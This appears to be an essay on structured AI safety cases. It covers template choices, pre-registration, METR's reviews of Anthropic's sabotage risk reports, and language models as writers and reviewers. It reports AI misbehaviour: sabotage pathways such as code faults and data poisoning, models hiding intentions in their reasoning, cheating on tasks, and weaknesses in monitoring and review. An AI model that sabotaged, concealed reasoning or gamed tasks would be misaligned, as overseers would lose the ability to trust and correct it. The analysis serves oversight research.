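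The case mainly demonstrates how to use the pattern, and Lee and colleagues say that their templates aren't a complete solution, so it would be unfair to judge it as if a government had based a decision on it. But the people who filled in this template had also designed it and had reviewed the literature on safety cases, so lack of training can't explain these gaps. An author with less experience would have faced the same choices.

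### Three shortcomings in 112 studies

Before designing the templates, Lee and colleagues reviewed published work on AI safety cases and structured safety arguments. They started with more than 3,000 search results, including duplicates, and selected 112 studies. They found three recurring shortcomings:

- **Limits on acceptable risk were vague.** Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without saying whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe, or how many failures would be too many.
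- **Authors didn't consistently say how good their evidence was.** Many mentioned red-teaming or stress tests but not whether the testers were independent, how much the tests covered, how recent they were, or whether anyone could repeat them.
- **Few studies dealt with what happens after release.** No more than 10% linked their claims to monitoring and to decisions about the system in use.

The choices a template leaves open cause the vague limits and contribute to the problems with evidence. An author who doesn't state a limit can decide after the test that the result was good enough, and one who doesn't say what was tested can leave out whatever the tests missed.

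The review is limited evidence of how common these problems are. Lee and colleagues give a figure only for monitoring after release, so readers can't tell how many studies had the other two shortcomings. Journal articles, preprints and conference papers make up 106 of the 112 studies, and several studies don't concern AI. The review is therefore better evidence of what researchers publish than of the safety cases developers use to make decisions. Lee and colleagues wrote the tender case after identifying these problems, but it still relies on a comparator whose safety they don't establish.

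### Deciding in advance and keeping a record

An author can remove much of the advantage of choosing by making the choices before seeing any results. In the example with five suites, naming one in advance reduces an unsafe model's chance of passing from 67% to 20%. Medical researchers similarly register a trial's main outcome before it begins. For a safety case, the author would write down the claim, comparator, tasks, pass mark, amount of testing and method of analysis, then give a dated copy to someone outside the team.

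Committing to a set of tests in advance works less well if the developer already knows roughly what the results will be. A company that has tested a model informally for months can choose the tests it expects the model to pass. The plan may also have to change if testing reveals a new ability or hazard. A reasonable rule would let the author add tests freely but require a written reason and an outsider's agreement to remove one.

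A record of rejected options helps when the author has chosen badly or changed the plan. Suppose the safety case reports one pass, and the record shows that the model failed the other four suites. With the earlier figures, an unsafe model would produce exactly one pass out of five about 41% of the time, and a safe model less than 0.1% of the time. The full results are therefore strong evidence that the model is unsafe, even though the single pass looked like evidence of safety. The record should also list deleted branches, rejected comparators and risks that the team decided not to test, with a reason for each. The record is less useful if it is incomplete, and a developer determined to hide a failed test could omit that test from it.

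If a developer runs several suites, the author also needs to choose a rule for combining their results before the tests. Requiring a pass on all five would be too strict, because a safe model that passes each one 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. Requiring four out of five would pass 92% of safe models and fewer than 1% of unsafe ones. These figures again assume that the suites are independent.

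Mandatory fields make authors address choices they hadn't noticed. Lee and colleagues' fields for comparators, thresholds, evidence quality and reassessment would prevent some of the omissions they found in the literature. But the tender case already has a comparator and a threshold, and the problem is what those entries mean. A more useful field would require authors to state what quantity the threshold limits and in what units, and to give an example of a result that would fail. If Lee and colleagues had written that an inconsistency rate of 8.1% would fail, a reader would have realised that 8% would pass.

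Chen and colleagues suggest that developers publish a short summary of marginal risk with every release. The summary would name the baselines and report the main differences in risk, so readers could notice when a developer changes its baseline. To guard against the boiling frog effect, the summary would need to include a baseline that stays the same across releases.

### Why a template can't make every choice

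If a template's writers made every choice themselves to avoid these problems, the template would fit almost no system. Even insulin pumps differ in their connectors and meters, and a general-purpose model has far more uses than a pump. A fixed comparator of two human reviewers makes no sense for a task that nobody did before, and a fixed list of risks would leave out any harm the writers hadn't foreseen. If the template also fixed the test tasks, developers who knew them could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly if the aim is to show that it lacks an ability.

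Setting the same pass mark for every developer would also mean that any mistake in it would affect them all, although reviewers would have only one pass mark to criticise.

Only people who know the system can say what it does, who uses it and how it might fail, so the template has to leave the scope and most of the list of risks to them. The confidence level, the rule for combining suites and the treatment of failed tests depend much less on the system, so a template could fix these. The choice of tasks falls in between. A template could require the developer to build a large pool of suitable tasks and an outsider to draw the test from it at random. The developer would still decide what went into the pool, but could no longer pick whichever suite the system passed.

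## Whether reviewers, software and language models catch the gaps

A badly chosen test or a missing claim does little harm if somebody notices it before the developer acts on the safety case. If reviewers reliably caught such errors, a developer could let untrained staff fill in the template and then correct their drafts. A program that caught the errors would reduce the cost further.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published several reports that work much like safety cases, and outsiders have reviewed them in detail. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 carried a very low but not quite negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Their conclusion rests on three general claims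 about Claude Opus 4 and on nine pathways by which it could do damage, such as planting faults in code or poisoning the data for later models. Anthropic kept most of this layout for its next sabotage report in 2026, so the two reports give some idea of how a common outline affects a reviewer's work.

### What METR saw and disputed

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about ten weeks on the first report. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff read the full text, including passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. They also saw a draft of the company's internal review and sample data from its tests. They sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions to confirm, for example that no training had quietly reduced the abilities METR cared about. They planned to check Anthropic's responses by interviewing employees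 who hadn't seen those responses. They completed only one interview before publishing, and it revealed no substantial inconsistency.

METR disputed steps under all three general claims. One claim was that Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks, and Anthropic's evidence included how easily people can trick the model into ignoring its rules. METR replied that this has almost no bearing on how well the model does complex work. Greenwell and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between evidence and claim.

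Another claim was that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that Anthropic hadn't said how complex the tasks had to be, and that hiding a bad aim might be simple. A model could learn during training not to write such thoughts down, without planning to deceive anyone. METR also asked how Anthropic had decided that sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would take complex actions, since both might be easy at a company that took no precautions.

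None of this changed the conclusion, and METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic had dealt with many of the dropped issues by revising its report in response to the draft.

The most instructive correction came from the checklist, where Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on reading that reasoning, and a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Someone who read only the report couldn't have found this error, because nothing in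 it was inconsistent. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5, and wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers increased its confidence in the test results. The Anthropic episode is a reason to base that confidence more on the follow-up questions than on the first answers.

### Right conclusions with weak arguments

METR had more objections to Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's main evidence that the model couldn't work on its own as a researcher was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's own published description of the model, which reports that three of the employees had first called such a replacement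 likely and two had called it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. Anthropic's statement was true of the final answers, but readers couldn't tell from it that almost a third of the group had first answered differently.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) adds that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to decide before a release won't have that evidence.

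METR (2026) was most critical of a different argument, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's risk report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only the report, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still finds the report's support inadequate after taking Anthropic's planned corrections into account.

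The reviewers caught serious gaps, and the planned corrections didn't close them. A board member who asked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would have heard "yes" and learned nothing about how sound the argument was. This matters for templates because people reuse arguments, and a flawed argument whose conclusion happens to be true for one model may become the next author's starting point for a more dangerous model.

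The reviewers and the company also sometimes disagree on the substance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

### Access, and who can check the reviewer

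The reviewers had very different access to information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its Risk Report and call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. For its November assessment, METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

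When reviewers get more access, the company has more secrets to protect. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had redacted a lot of METR's November work and acknowledged that this made the work harder for others to check. Anthropic also had the right to veto the March and October reviews. It didn't do so, but METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. METR takes no payment for its work, but it needs developers' permission to see anything internal.

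Even a reviewer with good access looks only at the part of the safety case in front of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse, starting in May 2025, that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report. METR's reviews from that period were about sabotage, so they didn't cover these filters. Clymer and colleagues' safeguards case includes a claim that the safeguards will stay in place. During the lapse, an author at Anthropic could have sincerely filled in that claim and supported it with a well-reasoned argument. To find the problem, a reviewer would have had to check which conversations passed through the filters.

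### How a familiar layout affects a reviewer

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs as Judges* that a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They cite Tim Kelly's observation that reviewers have to do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument in such a document. Reviewers who tire may check the presentation and barely examine the reasoning. A template puts each part of the argument where the reviewer expects it, which leaves more time for criticism.

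The two sabotage reports contain a likely example. In 2025, Anthropic listed conditions that would have to stay true for its assessment to apply to later models. One was that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale, since such a company might have weaker safeguards. The condition was missing from the 2026 report, and METR cited the earlier report in asking Anthropic to restore it. The omission would have been much harder to see without the 2025 report, because the 2026 list looked reasonable by itself.

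Anthropic also dropped the pathway about a model leaking information to damage its developer, which reduced the list from nine pathways in the 2025 report to eight in the 2026 report. METR doesn't comment on this in its review, and it endorses the step from the eight pathways to the conclusion that sabotage risk is low overall. METR may have considered the change and found it sensible, so this isn't proof of an oversight. But the remaining pathways are numbered one to eight, so the numbering doesn't show readers that one was removed.

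In this way, a layout can make a weak argument look complete. Redrawing the kettle safety cases as maps probably helped the student reviewers because it made them look at how the boxes were related instead of whether each one was filled in.

A layout can also include a separate section for the claim that the analysis is complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists "Claim 7: Threat modeling is sufficient" in its contents. Goemans and colleagues' template leaves several claims of this kind as unsupported side-claims at the edge of the diagram. Reviewers can more easily challenge a numbered claim with its own section, though an author can fill that section with weak reasons as easily as any other.

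### Estimating how much reviewers miss

A published review lists the errors that reviewers found, which doesn't reveal how many they missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their method works roughly for errors too. If two reviewers work separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of the total:

N ≈ (n_A × n_B) / m

where *n_A* and *n_B* are the numbers of errors each reviewer found and *m* is the number they both found.

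In the shorter of the two airspace cases that Greenwell and colleagues studied, one reviewer marked ten fallacies and the other marked eight, with four in common. The second reviewer therefore caught 40% of the fallacies that the first one caught. If the second reviewer's eight were also 40% of all the fallacies in the case, there were about 20. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so both would have missed about six. An overlap of four is far too small for a precise estimate, and the method assumes that every fallacy is equally easy to find. If some are hard for everybody to find, the true total is higher.

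The two reviews of Anthropic's 2025 report wouldn't give a fair estimate, because METR read a draft of the internal review while doing its own. Another way to measure a review is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. This doesn't require knowing how many real errors there are, although reviewers may catch planted errors more easily than natural ones. In March 2026, METR suggested that Anthropic deliberately test several of its internal checks, including the automated monitoring of Claude's work and the review of changes to its code.

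### Language models that fill in patterns

A language model can also write the case instead of an untrained author. Odu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce assurance cases from GSN patterns, and scored the text in the boxes by how closely it resembled cases written by people. Their measures included BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, and cosine similarity, which compares lists of numbers that represent the texts.

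Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) point out in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* that these measures ignore how the boxes connect. So they also compared the connections, using the cases from Odu and colleagues and a smaller set from Sivakumar and colleagues.

| | Cases from Sivakumar and colleagues | Cases from Odu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
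| Written by people | 2 | 5 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 32 | 185 |
| Average boxes in a human case | 11.5 | 24.2 |
| Average boxes in a GPT-4o case | 16.2 | 17.1 |
| Average cosine similarity of the text | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Human boxes with a GPT-4o counterpart | 99% | 75% |
| GPT-4o links that match a human link | 20% | 49% |
| Human links that GPT-4o reproduced | 17% | 53% |

(The last two rows count only links between boxes that have a counterpart. The printed formulas for these rows are identical, but the figures differ, so the second presumably divides by the number of human links.)

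Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that GPT-4o captures the content of a case more reliably than its structure. The evidence about content is weaker than it looks, because their formula pairs boxes to maximise total similarity but sets no minimum for any one pair. Almost any box can therefore be matched if there are enough boxes, and simply counting them would have given much the same result. In the first set, GPT-4o wrote more boxes than the human authors did, and 99% of the human boxes were matched. In the second set, it wrote 29% fewer, and 75% were matched.

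The links deserve more attention because each one is a claim that one statement supports another. The original data contained no links for the machine-written cases. Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add them afterwards, so the figures partly measure how well it does that separate task. An author can also arrange one argument in several valid ways, only one of which will match the reference. If GPT-4o does get half of the links wrong, it resembles the clinicians in the hospital programme, who knew the subject but struggled to connect it to a safety claim.

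None of these scores measures whether the argument is sound. "The assistant can send a document outside the company" and "The assistant can't send a document outside the company" have nearly identical wording but opposite meanings. "No internal file can leave through this tool" means roughly the same as the second sentence but shares few words with it. The expert's reference case may also have gaps. A model that copied it exactly, mistakes included, would get a perfect score, while one that added a missing side-claim would lose marks.

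GPT-4o dates from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra. These may well connect claims better. To find out, researchers would need experts to judge the arguments, because a higher similarity score would not show whether the claims were better connected.

### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues had four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review GSN cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They rewrote established criteria for reviewing assurance cases as formal rules and included these in the models' instructions. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. Yu and colleagues say that people still have to refine the reviews, because the models sometimes made things up or wrote comments too general to help an author. Stronger models have appeared since this study.

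They scored each review for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. A review could do well on all three and still miss the most important error. For the document assistant, "Consider providing more evidence for sub-claim 2" is coherent and sounds helpful, but the comment that would stop an unsafe release is "All 500 test documents were shorter than ten pages". Counting the known errors each review found would distinguish these two reviews much better.

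Yu and colleagues describe Kelly's four-stage method of review. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks the notation, checks that the author has written enough for a reader to follow the reasoning, and then tries to defeat the argument. A language model can do much of the first three stages from the document alone. It could probably also have caught Anthropic's survey problem if someone had given it both documents, because their accounts of the survey plainly differ. It couldn't have discovered the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning from the text. METR learned about that by asking a question that led Anthropic's staff to check their records.

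Companies have begun to use models in this role. Anthropic's August 2026 report has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which the company's own model reviews an argument about the company's models. This may be an easy way to find slips, but it isn't independent. In March, METR had advised Anthropic to use several different language models for important checks and have people verify the results, so that the outcome wouldn't depend on one model's blind spot. METR also raised the more worrying possibility that a message causing one copy of Claude to misbehave could also affect the copies monitoring it.

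### Programs that look at the shape of the argument

Ikhwantri and Marijan also trained programs to analyse a case as a network of boxes and links. One program learned to predict which boxes should be connected. It would rank a real link above a false one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reviewer could use it to find links that an author may have left out. But because it learns from the links authors usually make, it would be unlikely to flag a missing step that most authors also omit.

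Another program classified cases as written by a person or by a language model. It scored about 0.94 on F1, a measure with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives found. People wrote only seven of the 224 GSN cases in the data, so a program that answered "machine" every time would be right 97% of the time and would score 0.98 on F1 for the machine-written class. The result of 0.94 is much stronger evidence if the score gives both classes equal weight. Even then, the program might have learned to recognise the links that GPT-4o added for this study rather than the way GPT-4o writes arguments.

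If the program worked perfectly, a reviewer would know which safety cases a machine wrote and could read those more carefully, which is the use Ikhwantri and Marijan intend. They say that the method doesn't assess quality. The Nimrod safety case was bad even though people wrote it, and a machine may write a good one.

### A proposed builder, validator and registry

Lee and colleagues propose to connect writing and checking in one system with three parts:

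- The builder would help the developer write the safety case. It would take claims and evidence requirements from the risk assessment, add test results as they arrived, and keep every version.
- The validator would help a government body or an accredited outsider check the case for completeness and consistency, compare it with standards, and verify that the evidence is authentic.
- The registry would store the approved versions, so that oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes.

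Two of these would help with problems METR encountered. If the registry had held both sabotage reports, software could have listed the missing condition and the missing pathway within seconds, and a reviewer could have asked about each. If the builder had drawn the survey results directly from the original answers, it could have shown that an answer was missing.

Lee and colleagues present this as a plan for how the parts would work together, and they don't list software among their study's four contributions. Some of the validator's tasks are much harder than others. A program can check that every claim has evidence attached, as AdvoCATE already does. But checking that controls "remain effective over time" requires repeatedly testing the real system, which no software can do by reading the safety case.

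### When the author and the checker share a template

A builder and a validator that used the same template would tend to miss the same gaps. If the template for document assistants left out prompt injection, the builder wouldn't include a question about it, and the validator would still find every required claim present. The developer would then have two documents that appeared to confirm each other.

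In an invented example, a safety case has 20 gaps, ten in things the template mentions and ten in things it leaves out. A reviewer who works through the template finds eight of the first ten and none of the others, so 12 remain. A second reviewer who uses the template just as well would leave about ten. One who ignores the template and finds 40% of the remaining gaps would leave about seven. This reviewer is much worse at checking the template's claims but finds more of the remaining gaps because they also look outside it.

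The studies of language models show how this could happen, though they don't test it directly. GPT-4o wrote the cases in both sets that Ikhwantri and Marijan used, added the links, and was one of the four reviewers that Yu and colleagues tried. A company could easily use one model for all three jobs. If the model used the wrong criteria for, say, whether a list of hazards is complete, the error would affect both the draft and the review.

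METR's way of reviewing may offer some protection against this. METR compared Anthropic's reports with its own tests and outside research, neither of which was part of the company's argument. While measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, it found 19 attempts in which the model cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although its checks on the two models weren't identical. It used this and other misbehaviour to question whether Anthropic's tests would have caught every problem. A reviewer of a template-based safety case could also look beyond the author's argument by listing the ways the system might fail before opening the document, then checking which ones the author had covered.
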